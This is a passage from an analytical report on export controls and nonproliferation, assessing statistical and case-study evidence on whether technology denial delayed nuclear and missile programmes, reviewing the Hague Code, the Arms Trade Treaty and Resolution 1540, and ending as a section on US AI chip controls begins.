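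Skilled engineers were necessary in every case, and India could train them in large numbers. Its atomic energy establishment had run a training school since 1957. But the Condor II program ended despite its skilled engineers, and Pakistan chose not to build power reactors even though it had skilled engineers too.

Size is the condition with the most obvious exception, since Pakistan produced enriched uranium with a much smaller industrial base than India's. But a weapons programme needs only one plant, and its government may accept almost any sacrifice, whereas a reactor industry needs repeat orders. India could place those orders, and its builders became faster with practice. Kahuta gave Pakistan a weapon, and the PARAM gave India a modest computer business that still bought its chips abroad. Only the reactor programme grew into a broad domestic industry, and Indian firms were already making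 much of its equipment when Canada withdrew.

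## Whether denial delayed nuclear and missile programmes

The cases of India's rocket engine and Pakistan's centrifuges show what followed particular refusals. Political scientists have also compared many countries over several decades to find out what usually happens, looking at whether governments start weapons programmes, whether they finish them, and how long they take.

Technology denial can affect whether a government starts a nuclear or missile programme, how long the programme takes, or whether it succeeds, and it can affect one of these without the others. A government that expects suppliers to refuse may never start. Another may start anyway, take twice as long, and still succeed. Researchers therefore need to count the governments that never began and the years of delay, as well as the weapons built.

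The clubs keep their export refusals confidential, so outsiders cannot measure denial across many countries. Researchers instead study things that are easier to observe, such as foreign help, domestically built centrifuges and American sanctions, which provide only indirect evidence about the effects of denial.

### Help with sensitive technology

Kroenig's *Importing the Bomb* (2009) provides the strongest statistical evidence that supply matters. It compares 156 countries from 1945 to 2000 to test whether "sensitive nuclear assistance" made a state more likely to acquire nuclear weapons. This means help with designing or building a weapon, a significant quantity of weapons-grade material, or help with an enrichment or reprocessing plant. The definition excludes reactors, fuel services and missiles.

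He expected such help to matter because a proven design lets engineers skip years of trial and error, and because foreign experts bring skills that blueprints don't contain. Chinese technicians stayed at Pakistan's enrichment plant until it was fully working. Help can also make a programme cheaper, and a faster programme gives other governments less time to interfere. In 1958 Israel had an atomic energy commission and a small research reactor. France then supplied a plutonium-producing reactor, a reprocessing plant and a weapon design, and Israel had a bomb by 1967. By the time American intelligence understood how far the programme had got, the US government had few ways left to stop it.

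Kroenig listed 12 recipients: China, Israel, Japan, Pakistan, Taiwan, Iraq, Brazil, Egypt, Iran, Algeria, Libya and North Korea. Three of them (China, Israel and Pakistan) had nuclear weapons by 2000, compared with six of the roughly 144 other countries. But the recipients were more industrialised and more likely to have a long-standing rival, so the raw comparison exaggerates the effect of the help.

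To allow for this, he used a hazard model, which estimates the chance that a state acquires weapons in a given year if it has not already done so. The coefficient for foreign help was 2.093, which means that help multiplied this chance by e^2.093, or about 8.1. He repeated the analysis for the 18 countries that had a weapons programme, and for a matched sample that compared each recipient with a country of similar wealth, industry, rivalries and alliances that had received no help.

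| Comparison | Coefficient (standard error) | Risk with help, relative to without | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 156 countries | 2.093 (0.641) | 8.1 times | 2.3 to 28 times |
| 18 countries with a weapons programme | 1.478 (0.694) | 4.4 times | 1.1 to 17 times |
| Matched sample of 48 countries | 2.552 (1.029) | 12.8 times | 1.7 to 96 times |

The ranges are calculated from his standard errors with the usual formula, e^(b ± 1.96 × standard error). They are wide because only three recipients acquired weapons in the period. Dropping any one of the three from the data made no difference to the result, but dropping any two made the effect statistically insignificant. Kroenig considers this unsurprising, since only one positive case then remains. That is fair, but the result still depends on three of the 156 countries in the study.

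Another problem is that suppliers choose whom to help. Kroenig found in a companion article, *Exporting the Bomb*, that they do so mainly for strategic reasons, such as sharing an enemy with the recipient. The Soviet Union helped China partly because it feared an American attack on the Chinese mainland. But a state with a dangerous enemy also has more reason to want a bomb and to pay whatever it costs. The hazard model controls for this only with a yes-or-no variable for having an enduring rival, which treats a mild rivalry the same as a threat to the state's survival. So some of the effect that the model attributes to foreign help probably comes from recipients wanting the bomb more.

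Many of the countries without help had never asked for it, so the estimate that help multiplies the risk by 4.4 does not mean that refusing help cuts the risk by 77%. That would be true only if those countries had asked and been refused.

The estimate is also hard to convert into years of delay. If a state with foreign help had a 10% chance (an invented figure) of finishing its bomb in any year, it would take ten years on average. Without the help, its chance would be about 2.3% a year and the average wait about 44 years. Few governments would pay for a programme that long, so an effect of this size would mostly lead states to abandon their programmes rather than finish them late.

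Two other findings suggest limits to what denial could have achieved. Six of the nine states that acquired weapons in the period did so without any of the foreign help that Kroenig counts. Domestic industry also mattered more in his models than foreign help. A country that made its own steel and could generate more than 5,000 megawatts of electricity was about 30 times as likely to acquire weapons as a similar country without that industrial capacity. Export controls on nuclear goods do little to keep a country from building steel mills and power stations.

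Foreign help did not guarantee success either. Libya bought most of an enrichment plant from the Khan network and never got it working. Alexander Montgomery, another political scientist, had argued in 2005 that states would struggle to use such purchases without long experience of their own. Egypt is a difficult case for Kroenig's theory. He presents it as a country that lacks a bomb because suppliers kept turning it away, but he also lists French help with reprocessing from 1980. He could answer that the help was not substantial, but his variable does not separate large transfers from small ones.

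### Help with reactors

Most of the nuclear trade that the clubs allow involves civilian reactors and fuel under inspection. Matthew Fuhrmann argued in *Spreading Temptation* (2009) that this trade also spreads weapons. He collected more than 2,000 civilian nuclear cooperation agreements signed between 1950 and 2000, and found that countries receiving civilian help were more likely to start and complete weapons programmes, especially if they faced a military threat. Civilian projects train engineers and make a later weapons programme look cheaper. India, for example, used a Canadian research reactor for its 1974 nuclear test.

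Kroenig got the opposite result from his own data. In every model, countries that had ever received foreign help in building a research or power reactor were less likely to acquire nuclear weapons, though the result was statistically significant only in some. He suggested that the NPT's bargain might be working, with countries giving up the bomb in return for civilian technology.

The two results may differ partly because Fuhrmann and Kroenig measured help differently. Fuhrmann counted agreements, many of which covered things other than building reactors, so a country with many partners scored higher than one with a single partner. Kroenig recorded only whether a country had received help. NPT membership was also associated with a lower risk of acquiring weapons in all of Kroenig's models, and suppliers increasingly sold to NPT members. Kroenig's reactor variable may therefore partly identify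 countries that had already decided against the bomb.

Miller (2017), in *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation*, suggested that the danger might be smaller than Fuhrmann thought. He accepted that a nuclear energy programme makes a country technically more able to build a bomb. But he argued that it also draws the attention of foreign governments, which makes a secret weapons effort easier to detect, and gives the country more to lose from sanctions. He found that countries with nuclear energy programmes had not been significantly more likely to seek or acquire weapons.

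South Korea, which gave up reprocessing in the 1970s under threats to its reactor supply, fits Miller's account. If Miller is right, the threat of denial works best when a supplier already sells the buyer something it values, and a supplier that refuses everything from the start gives up that influence.

### Small teams and slow programmes

The case against relying on controls starts with the gas centrifuge. In *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes* (2014), Kemp, a nuclear engineer at MIT, examined how centrifuges developed in twenty countries, along with formerly secret American and British studies. He concluded that nearly any state could now build a basic 1960s centrifuge without foreign help or materials that export controls can reach.

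Nextgov's *Expert* (2014) reported that, by Kemp's count, 14 countries had acquired centrifuges with minimal technical and human resources. Peter Jenkins, a former British ambassador to the IAEA, put the figure at 13 of 20. Kemp's article, as quoted in Milan's *Progress in uranium enrichment for weapons* (2025), describes a plant that a handful of engineers and a few dozen technicians could build to enrich enough uranium for one bomb a year. The plant would fit in a school cafeteria and run on one diesel generator, and it might have cost as little as $20 million in 2014.

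A basic centrifuge enriches uranium slowly, but a state can compensate by building more of them. Engineers measure enrichment in separative work units (SWU), and the uranium for one simple bomb takes roughly 5,000 SWU. According to NEI Magazine, Urenco's early centrifuges produced 1 SWU a year or less, while those it had by 2004 produced almost 100. A bomb a year would therefore take about 5,000 of the early machines or 50 of the later ones. Withholding the later machines would not prevent a state from making thousands of the early ones.

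Governments also lost control of the centrifuge design early. According to the National Security Archive, American occupation authorities in West Germany rejected a Brazilian request in June 1954 to buy centrifuges that would have needed many years to make enough uranium for a bomb. But in 1960 Gernot Zippe, an Austrian engineer who had worked on centrifuges in the Soviet Union, described a much better machine in a report for the University of Virginia. The American government distributed the report, and the head of Iraq's centrifuge programme later obtained a copy. Australia's centrifuge programme began with two engineers and had no more than six researchers in its first three years.

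Nextgov reported that Kemp thought access to technology constrained states until the 1970s and 1980s. The Nuclear Suppliers Group did not control dual-use goods until 1992, so the clubs may have started seriously restricting centrifuge parts only after most states could do without the restricted ones. Kemp also told MIT News that existing non-proliferation policies would not have stopped past centrifuge programmes.

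His evidence is stronger on what a competent team can do than on what most governments achieve. A country with a working centrifuge still needs an enrichment plant before it can make a bomb. Some of the builders, such as Britain and the Netherlands, were rich countries that faced no sanctions and could buy whatever they needed. Iraq had the report and plenty of money, but Kroenig notes that between 1981 and 1991 it tried centrifuges, chemical enrichment, ion exchange and lasers before settling on electromagnets, and that it spent many billions of dollars without getting a weapon.

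In *Achieving Nuclear Ambitions* (2012), the political scientist Jacques Hymans counts seven states that launched nuclear weapons projects before 1970. All seven succeeded, in about seven years on average. Only three of the ten that started later succeeded, and those three took about 17 years. He attributes the difference mainly to management, since most of the later projects were in countries whose rulers interfered in technical decisions, rewarded loyalty over competence and drove good scientists away.

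If Hymans is right, the clubs have been credited with delays that governments caused themselves. His theory also helps to reconcile Kemp's argument with the record, because a small, well-run team may be all a country needs, but many governments may be unable to organise one. Bad management and denial probably reinforced each other, though, because a government that cannot run a long research programme will want to buy finished equipment, which is what suppliers can most easily refuse.

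Comparing the periods before and after 1970 cannot show how much each cause contributed, because suppliers began coordinating in the same decade the projects slowed down. Coordinated controls on dual-use goods came too late to explain slow progress in the 1970s and 1980s. Before then, controls on these goods could have slowed projects only where individual governments acted on their own, as some did over Pakistan's inverter purchases.

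Some programmes also take a long time because the government wants them to. In *Proliferation Persuasion*, Volpe (2015) notes that most states with the technology to make bomb material have put off building a weapon or decided against it, and he examines how they use this ability as a bargaining tool. It would be wrong to attribute the years such a state goes without a bomb to denial, because the state chose not to build one.

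### The threat of sanctions

Miller (2014), in *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions*, argued that the threat of sanctions deterred some countries from seeking nuclear weapons. American laws of the late 1970s made it credible that Washington would cut off a country that sought the bomb, so governments that depended on American trade or protection did not start. Only governments with little to lose went ahead, and sanctions could not stop them. Sanctions have a poor reputation because India, Pakistan and North Korea all built weapons in spite of them, but Miller argued that this reputation comes from looking only at the cases where sanctions were imposed.

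Studying only the sanctions that were imposed can be very misleading. In a hypothetical case, ten governments want a bomb, and eight of them depend heavily on the United States. The threat of sanctions deters those eight. The other two start programmes and continue them after Washington imposes sanctions. Anyone who studied only the imposed sanctions would find that none of them worked, although the threat had prevented eight of the ten programmes.

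Miller tested the argument on a global sample of countries from 1950 to 2000, a new list of American sanctions, and the histories of South Korea and Taiwan. In the statistical analysis, he found that countries dependent on the United States were less likely to pursue weapons after the sanctions policy began. In his doctoral thesis, *Hegemony and nuclear proliferation* (2014), he went further and argued that this deterrent effect largely explains why fewer states now try to get nuclear weapons. According to Brown University's *Nicholas Miller*, nearly a dozen countries started programmes between 1960 and 1980, and only a couple have done so since.

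The thesis also qualifies the claim that sanctions cannot stop programmes already under way. Sanctions can stop such programmes if the government depends on the United States and had underestimated the chance of being punished, as was the case with Taiwan.

These findings concern sanctions, which can deprive a country of aid, loans and military support, whereas a supplier club withholds only the goods it controls. Sanctions and supplier controls are connected, because some of the American laws penalise trade in the items that the clubs control. But a club that only refuses goods should not expect the deterrent effect that Miller found.

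Other causes could also explain much of the decline. The NPT entered into force in 1970, and most countries joined it. Some of the states with the strongest motives already had the bomb. In H-Diplo/ISSF's *Roundtable XI-9* (2019), a set of reviews of Miller's later book, Andrew Coe objected that Miller neglects the Soviet Union. Coe and Jane Vaynman had argued that the two superpowers colluded to stop the spread of nuclear weapons despite their rivalry. Their theory explains why Soviet allies such as Poland and East Germany also went without the bomb, which dependence on the United States cannot explain. It also suggests that the early supplier talks, which included Moscow from the start, owed much of their effect to what each superpower could demand of its own side.

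Ariel Petrovics is more sceptical of coercion. In *Nuclear (De)Proliferation*, Petrovics (2018) combined 14 existing datasets into more than 8,000 yearly observations of countries between 1945 and 2012. She found that the most common coercive tactics were more likely to encourage proliferation than to reverse it. A policy's effect on the target government's sense of its own security mattered most, and she recommends reducing the wish for a bomb over reducing the means to build one. In *The Right Tool*, Petrovics (2021) criticised the habit of classing policies as successes or failures, because this hides cases where pressure made the target try harder.

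Petrovics's results and Miller's conflict less than they seem to. Miller found that pressure succeeded mostly with governments that had not started programmes, while Petrovics studied attempts to reverse existing ones. Both found that pressure works poorly against programmes already under way, though Miller found an exception for dependent states. They disagree more about whether pressure can make matters worse, which Miller's study was not designed to detect.

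### Missile programmes

Researchers have done less statistical work on missiles than on nuclear programmes, and most of the evidence on the MTCR comes from case studies. Dinshaw Mistry, who wrote some of the most detailed, argued in *Beyond the MTCR* (2003) that the regime had held back several countries' missile programmes but could not by itself contain the more determined ones. Argentina's Condor II was among the programmes held back, while those of Pakistan and Iran were among the more determined.

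Ellis (2001), in *Beyond Nonproliferation*, examined the sellers that kept such programmes going, chiefly Russia, China and North Korea. He concluded that the usual non-proliferation tools left most of this trade unaffected, though in some cases they slowed a programme, made it more expensive or politically difficult, or stigmatised it. *Limiting the proliferation of WMD means of delivery* (2022) still treated the MTCR's limitations as acknowledged and suggested giving governments better reasons to apply export controls.

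The nuclear statistics are a weak test of how much an alternative supplier shortens a delay, but the missile cases suggest that the effect is large. Buyers who were refused Scud-type missiles could turn to North Korea, while India found no replacement for Russia's cryogenic engine technology and took twenty years to develop its own.

### Counting the years in Pakistan

The delay caused by denial is the time a programme took minus the time it would have taken without denial. Both times are uncertain, and so is the date from which to count.

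Any delay to Pakistan's programme is hard to measure because its start and end can each be dated in more than one way. Most histories date the decision to build a bomb to 1972, while Kroenig dates the first sensitive foreign help to 1974. Khan's arrival at Kahuta and France's withdrawal are two other possible starting points. Kroenig believes Pakistan assembled its first weapon in 1990, but it did not test one until 1998. The two earlier recipients on his list offer a rough estimate of how long a programme takes without denial. China tested a bomb six years after Soviet help began in 1958, and Israel had one eight years after French help began in 1959, so seven years is a reasonable first guess.

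| Counting from | Years to first weapon (1990) | Implied delay | Years to first test (1998) | Implied delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision to build a bomb, 1972 | 18 | 11 | 26 | 19 |
| First sensitive foreign help, 1974 | 16 | 9 | 24 | 17 |
| Khan in charge of Kahuta, 1976 | 14 | 7 | 22 | 15 |
| French withdrawal, 1978 | 12 | 5 | 20 | 13 |

The measured delay for the same programme therefore ranges from 5 to 19 years. The 1998 column is the easiest to reject, because Pakistan had weapons for years before it tested one. Bell (2023) includes American deals to keep Pakistan's arsenal opaque among US non-proliferation efforts, so the wait before the test reflects diplomacy as well as engineering.

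Choosing a starting date is harder, because it depends on which effect is being measured. Counting from 1978 is right for the effect of France's withdrawal, and counting from 1972 is better for the effect of all the obstacles Pakistan faced. The seven-year benchmark also makes denial look more effective. China decided to build a bomb some years before Soviet help arrived, and counting from that decision would lengthen the benchmark and shorten the implied delays.

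Even a correct number of years would not measure the clubs' effect. Pakistan had less industry to draw on than China or Israel's French partners, which would have slowed it under any rules. China, then outside the NSG, also gave Pakistan enriched uranium, enrichment technology and a weapon design between 1981 and 1986. This made up for part of what NSG members had refused to supply, so the table shows only the delay that remained.

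Secrecy adds further errors. Governments rarely announce when they start a programme, so researchers have to guess the date from purchases, budgets and later testimony. Kroenig argues that outsiders usually learn of secret transfers within a few years. That is plausible for completed plants, but less so for small programmes that a government quietly closed. Missing those programmes would make denial look less effective than it was.

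Many policies also operated at the same time. Bell credits American success to sanctions, leverage over civilian energy programmes, cooperation with Moscow, pressure to sign the NPT, and bargains with individual states. A country that gave up its programme between 1975 and 1990 had usually faced several of these at once. Gartzke and Kroenig (2014) found little systematic evidence that nuclear postures and policies meaningfully affect the spread of weapons, which makes that explanation less likely. The effects of the other policies are hard to separate because they have operated together since the 1970s and there are too few programmes to compare.

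### Whether denial stops determined states

Where the studies overlap, they find that denial seldom stops a government that badly wants a weapon and can bear the cost. The sanctions Miller studied did not stop the insulated regimes, Ellis found most secondary missile trade unaffected, and six states in Kroenig's data built bombs without sensitive help. Denial can still make such governments' work slower and more expensive. Kroenig's estimates support this, since states with help did better than similar states without it.

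Researchers disagree over whether to pay more attention to states' ability to build weapons or their motives for wanting them. Kroenig concluded that scholars should focus more on which states can build weapons and less on which want them. Kemp thought technology controls were becoming inadequate and policy might have to return to motives, and Petrovics agrees with him about motives.

Kroenig and Kemp may disagree partly because they studied different periods. In Kroenig's three successful cases, foreign help began in 1958, 1959 and 1974, when most countries could not build an enrichment or reprocessing plant on their own. Kemp argues that this barrier fell in the 1970s and 1980s. If both are right, denying sensitive technology delayed programmes considerably early on and has delayed them less since. But Kemp's argument covers centrifuges, and a state that wants an advanced missile or a modern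 reactor may still face a barrier like the earlier one.

Denial seems to work best on governments that are undecided or have something else to lose, such as those of Argentina, South Korea and Taiwan. Supplier governments often make a broader claim, but the evidence for this narrower one is much better than for any general estimate of how many years denial delays a programme.

### What governments did with the time

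Delay is useful only if someone uses the time to change the buyer's mind or prepare for the result. In South Korea and Taiwan, the United States changed the governments' minds by combining pressure with a security guarantee that both valued. In Argentina, the delay lasted until a president who did not want the missile took office.

Pakistan's case was different. American officials knew that export controls would only delay its enrichment programme. After the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan in 1979, the United States needed Pakistan's help against the Soviet army, and in 1981 it resumed large-scale aid despite the programme. The controls may have given the United States several more years to stop the programme, but it gave priority to opposing the Soviet army.

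North Korea's plutonium production stayed frozen for about eight years under its 1994 agreement with the United States. The agreement collapsed in 2002, partly over North Korea's enrichment programme, and the country tested a weapon in 2006. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, argues that such cases fit a pattern in which the United States has repeatedly punished adversaries, including Iraq, Iran and Libya, even after they took steps to limit their nuclear programmes (CNAS 2019). Threats of sanctions were hard to believe before the 1970s, but on this account governments now doubt the promise to lift them. A state that expects punishment either way has little reason to use a delay for bargaining.

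The motives for seeking nuclear weapons may be getting stronger. Miller (2024), in *The Future of Nuclear Proliferation after the War in Ukraine*, writes that Russia's invasion showed how a nuclear power can attack a neighbour while using nuclear threats to keep others out. He does not expect a rush to acquire nuclear weapons, because governments have managed several of the same pressures before. But they used alliances and sanctions as well as export controls, and in earlier work he attributed most of the decline in new programmes to countries' dependence on the United States.

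## Agreements open to all states

The members of a supplier club agree on what not to sell, and the states that want to buy have no say in the rules. Some club members have also backed agreements that any state may join. These complement the clubs by setting common norms or having members tell one another what they are doing.

These agreements differ in breadth (how many states join, and which ones) and in depth (how much members must do that they would not have done anyway). Governments drafting an agreement usually have to give up some of one to get more of the other.

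| | States | Who takes part | Main duty | Binding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear Suppliers Group | 48 | Those the members admit | Refuse certain sales | Politically |
| MTCR | 35 | Those the members admit | Refuse certain sales | Politically |
| Hague Code of Conduct | 145 | Any state that subscribes | Declare missile policies, announce launches | Politically |
| Arms Trade Treaty | 118 | Any state that joins | Refuse certain arms sales, report the arms trade | Legally |
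| UN Resolution 1540 | 193 | Every UN member, automatically | Maintain export controls | Legally |

### The Hague Code of Conduct

The Hague Code of Conduct against Ballistic Missile Proliferation began inside the MTCR. Van Diepen (2022), who worked on missile policy at the State Department while governments were drafting the code, tells its history in *Origins and Development of the Hague Code of Conduct*. By the mid-1990s, he writes, the missile programmes that worried the MTCR's members were buying from outsiders such as North Korea or making their own parts. Canada proposed a global treaty against medium-range missiles, but no other member supported it. In August 1998 North Korea fired a rocket over Japan, which showed how far a state could get despite export controls.

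European members began looking for ways to reduce the demand for missiles. Some also wanted a worldwide agreement to answer the criticism that the small MTCR lacked "legitimacy". Britain suggested a code that would bind governments politically but not legally, and in 1999 the United States stopped opposing such ideas. The MTCR's members agreed on a first draft in October 2000 and handed the text to France a year later. Representatives of 86 countries discussed it in Paris in February 2002, and 96 countries attended a second round in Madrid. The Code opened in The Hague in November 2002 with 93 subscribers. Countries outside the MTCR therefore had less than a year to negotiate a text that its members had been discussing for three years.

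The drafters wanted every country to be able to carry out the Code. States that relied on missiles would have rejected a ban, and a text that accepted missiles for everyone would have encouraged their spread. The drafters also feared that a government with a suspect programme would subscribe to get help or respectability. Early plans to reward countries for giving up missiles therefore shrank to a line in the preamble, under which subscribers "may wish to consider" cooperating with one another. Dinshaw Mistry and Mark Smith (2005) similarly concluded that leaving out incentives and cruise missiles had made the Code easier to negotiate.

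FRS's *Key documents about the HCoC*, published by the Foundation for Strategic Research in Paris, reproduces the text. Subscribers promise to:

- exercise "maximum possible restraint" in developing, testing and deploying ballistic missiles that can carry weapons of mass destruction, and reduce their stocks where possible;
- give no help to missile programmes in countries that may be developing such weapons in breach of their treaty obligations;
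- send the others an annual declaration that outlines their missile and space-launch policies and gives the number and general class of rockets they launched in the previous year;
- notify the others before they launch a ballistic missile or a space rocket, giving its general class, the planned time window, the launch area and the direction.

None of this limits how many missiles a state may have or how far they may fly. Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, noted in *Annual meeting of subscribing States to the Hague Code of Conduct* (2026) that no treaty limits the spread, acquisition or use of missiles either. Brockmann and Héau point out in *The Hague Code of Conduct against Ballistic Missile Proliferation* that the Code also has no means of checking what subscribers declare.

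Qatar became the 145th state to subscribe to the Hague Code of Conduct in March 2024, according to FRS's *Jordan takes the Chairmanship of the Code* (2026), and there were still 145 subscribers in August 2026. China, Pakistan, Iran and North Korea remain outside. Smith wrote in *The Hague Code of Conduct* (2017) that membership had grown "but not to the most pertinent states", though India, which subscribed in June 2016, is an important exception. Only about 27 states had ballistic missiles in 2022, so most subscribers gave up nothing by promising restraint.

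It is hard to judge how well subscribers keep their promises because they do not publish who has filed declarations or notices. Maitre and Meyzonnade (2022), in *The HCoC at Twenty*, report that about a third of subscribers sent an annual declaration in 2005 and more than two thirds did a few years later. They call the record of states with missiles or space rockets "perfectly satisfactory". Both work on a project that the EU funds to promote the Code, so this is a friendly assessment. Much of the improvement came after subscribers introduced a simplified form for states with little to declare, which made reporting easier but no more informative.

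The states with the most to report have reported less consistently. Russia suspended its reporting at one point before India joined. According to the Arms Control Association, Russia gave two reasons. It complained that some members did not announce their launches, and the United States had never done so through the Code. The other members had also refused to make the reports and notices more optional, which Russia wanted so that Brazil, China, India, Iran and Pakistan might join.

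Russia's proposal would have accepted a weaker duty to announce launches in exchange for wider membership. A hypothetical example shows when this would produce more notices. Suppose that members launch 60 missiles a year and outsiders launch 40. Under a firm duty, members announce 90% of their launches, or 54. Under an optional duty, the outsiders join too, but the enlarged membership announces only half of its 100 launches, or 50. The optional duty would produce more notices only if members announced more than 54% of all launches, and even then the unannounced launches might be the ones neighbours most wanted to know about.

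### The Arms Trade Treaty

The Arms Trade Treaty contains much deeper commitments on paper. The UN General Assembly adopted it in 2013, and it has been in force since 24 December 2014. It covers conventional weapons, from tanks, warships and missiles to small arms, but not dual-use goods.

Under Article 6 of the Arms Trade Treaty, a party must refuse an arms export that would violate a UN Security Council arms embargo or another of its international obligations. It must also refuse if it knows at the time of the decision that the weapons would be used for genocide, crimes against humanity or certain war crimes. If Article 6 does not prohibit the export, Article 7 requires the exporting government to assess whether the weapons could undermine peace and security, or could help someone commit terrorism, organised crime or a serious violation of humanitarian or human rights law. The government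 must then consider whether measures such as guarantees from the buyer would reduce the danger, and refuse the export if an "overriding" risk remains.

The treaty leaves the assessment to the exporting government, and its terms "knows" and "overriding" are hard to interpret. Two parties can reach opposite conclusions about the same buyer, as can two members of a supplier club. SIPRI reports that the parties had difficult discussions in 2025 about arms transfers to Israel and to the warring sides in Sudan.

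The treaty had 118 parties in August 2026, and another 25 states had signed without ratifying, according to Solmirano's *Status of Participation* (2026). About 93% of European states are parties, compared with 23% of Asian states. Of the 50 largest arms exporters in 2021–2025, 33 were parties, 11 had only signed and five had done neither. The United States, the largest exporter, signed the treaty but notified the UN on 18 July 2019 that it did not intend to become a party (ATT Secretariat, 2026). Russia has never signed. China, a major exporter outside Wassenaar, joined in July 2020, but joining did not oblige it to accept other states' judgements about a buyer.

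Each party must also report its arms imports and exports by 31 May every year. *Status of Reporting* (Nijs, 2026), a presentation for the treaty's secretariat, shows that 87% of the reports due for 2015 have arrived, compared with 61% of those due for 2025. These figures are not directly comparable because governments have had ten more years to send in the 2015 reports. A fairer comparison uses the share of reports that had arrived by the first annual conference after the year they cover.

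| Year covered | Reports received by the next conference | Reports received by August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 72% | 87% |
| 2017 | 54% | 75% |
| 2020 | 54% | 75% |
| 2023 | 57% | 72% |
| 2024 | 64% | 69% |
| 2025 | 61% | 61% |

On this measure, reporting fell sharply in the first few years and has since recovered a little. Late reports can raise the rate a lot. If those for 2025 arrive at the same pace as those for 2023, the rate will end up around 76%. Some reports may be missing more because states lack staff than because they want to hide anything, since the 11 late reports that arrived between March and August 2026 all came from the Bahamas, Samoa and Seychelles.

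Openness has declined more clearly. Governments kept 8% of the 2015 reports from the public and 30% of those for 2025. Outsiders can read about 49 of the 115 reports due for 2025. The treaty also lacks the compulsory review conference that most comparable treaties hold every five years, according to *Reviewing the Arms Trade Treaty* (2026) by UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute. Instead, the parties have agreed to write a five-year strategy by 2027.

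### Resolution 1540

The UN Security Council adopted Resolution 1540 unanimously on 28 April 2004 under Chapter VII of the UN Charter, which lets the Council bind every member, so no state had to join. The resolution is meant to keep weapons of mass destruction from terrorists, smugglers and other non-state actors, and paragraph 3(d) obliges each state to maintain "appropriate effective" export controls.

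The resolution has no control list of its own. It defines the materials that states must control partly by reference to "relevant multilateral treaties and arrangements", which include the supplier clubs. That gives governments outside the clubs a legal reason to copy the clubs' lists, and many have.

UN figures show that 185 states have sent the Council's 1540 committee a first report on their laws and eight have not. In a debate in August 2025, members of the Council called for an end to a political deadlock that had left the committee without a programme of work and with vacant expert posts, according to the UN. But *1540 in Focus* (2026), a newsletter of the UN disarmament office, reports that the committee did publish its first reference guide on export controls, which is voluntary. A country can thus meet the reporting standard with a good law and very few people to enforce it.

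### Whether open agreements make the clubs more acceptable

Some of the Code's founders hoped it would make the MTCR look more legitimate. This was unlikely, because many governments outside the MTCR were not prepared to endorse the regime. The negotiators therefore wrote a text that was compatible with the MTCR but did not mention it. Subscribers promise to be careful about helping other countries' space-launch programmes, and not to help missile programmes in countries that may be breaking their treaty obligations on weapons of mass destruction. But they have not accepted the MTCR's control list or its presumption of denial.

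UN votes support the same conclusion. In December 2022 the General Assembly backed the Code by 167 votes to 2, with 9 abstentions. The Code then had 143 subscribers, one of which voted against, so at least 25 non-subscribers voted for it. But 94 states voted that year for China's resolution against undue restrictions on peaceful trade. Since the UN has 193 members, at least 68 states voted for both. Approval of the open agreement did not end the complaint about the clubs, although the complaint might have been stronger without the agreement.

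Few states have moved from the Code towards the MTCR. In June 2016 the MTCR's chair, Piet de Klerk, invited every subscriber to the Code to become a formal adherent of the regime, according to the MTCR. At the end of 2023 the Code had at least 109 subscribers outside the MTCR, but Brockmann and Héau counted four adherents in all. India subscribed to the Code and entered the MTCR in the same year, but it had been seeking a place in the clubs for years with American support, and the subscription was probably a credential for that campaign. China's entry into the Arms Trade Treaty suggests that an open agreement can attract a state that a club has not admitted. Joining did not improve China's view of the clubs, and the following year China proposed its first resolution against export restrictions.

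Resolution 1540 probably did the most to spread club rules, though it did so through legal obligation and convenience. The dispute over fairness continued in the Security Council, where members still disagreed in August 2025 about export controls and peaceful uses.

### Whether they are too weak to matter

Russia's conduct makes the Hague Code easy to criticise. Russia subscribes to the code, yet in January 2026 it fired 13 ballistic missiles and an Oreshnik, a medium-range ballistic missile, at Ukraine, according to the *EU Statement at the 25th Annual Regular Meeting* (2026) from the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS). The statement adds that North Korea has supplied Russia with ballistic missiles. Buying them is hard to reconcile with subscribers' promise not to support missile programmes like North Korea's. The other subscribers can do little about it, because decisions require a consensus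 of those present. In 2022 their annual meeting broke up early because they could not agree on whether its public statement should mention Russia's invasion of Ukraine.

Missile trends are also weak evidence that the Code worked. Brockmann and Héau report that the number of states with ballistic missiles fell from 34 in 2002 to at least 27 in 2022, while the number with cruise missiles, which the Code does not cover, rose from 3 to at least 25. The Code may not explain this difference, because many states were scrapping old Soviet missiles, and those that kept ballistic missiles deployed more types of them. Brockmann and Héau call the Code's effect "difficult to discern".

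The better evidence concerns launch notices. The United States once sent none through the Code but now does. It was already notifying Russia under a 1988 agreement, and still does, so the gain is that the other subscribers now hear of its launches too. Subscribers kept exchanging notices in 2022, after Russia invaded Ukraine. China is under no such duty, but it warned the United States and other "relevant countries" before it tested an intercontinental missile over the Pacific in 2024, according to Pacific Forum's *Mitigating Miscalculation* (2026). Governments have their own reasons to give such warnings, since they do not want a test mistaken for an attack. An agreement that requires only what governments already find useful will be shallow, but it can still make them do it more regularly.

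The Arms Trade Treaty is harder to judge because its annual reports cover the weapons that were traded, not the sales that governments refused. The reports could look similar whether the treaty stopped many sales or none. For Resolution 1540, the visible change is in national laws. Many more states have nuclear control lists than belong to the NSG, but EU law and trade incentives account for some of those lists.

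Governments that want stricter commitments than the Code's have started to ask for them separately. The Code sets no deadline for launch notices and does not define precisely which launches need one, according to FRS's *Joint Statement on Notifications of Ballistic Missile Launches*. In 2022 subscribers failed to agree on a definition or on adding cruise missiles. On 11 August 2026, after missile tests in the Pacific that had not followed the usual practice, 41 governments called on all states to give at least 24 hours' notice of long-range launches, in a text published by the Finnish Foreign Ministry as *Joint Statement on Notifications of Ballistic Missile Launches* (2026). The Code has more than three times as many subscribers.

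## Export controls on AI chips

No supplier club has agreed to control the advanced chips that companies use to train AI models. The United States wrote the main rules alone, starting in October 2022, and some of its partners have adopted controls that partly match them. Like CoCom's rules, the American ones have a declared target. The strictest apply to companies headquartered in Macau or in any of 22 countries under an American arms embargo, including Russia, Iran and, most importantly, China. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a client note from the law firm Morrison Foerster, describes the aim as limiting Chinese companies' access to the computing power they need to develop and run leading AI models.

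### Why chips are the control point

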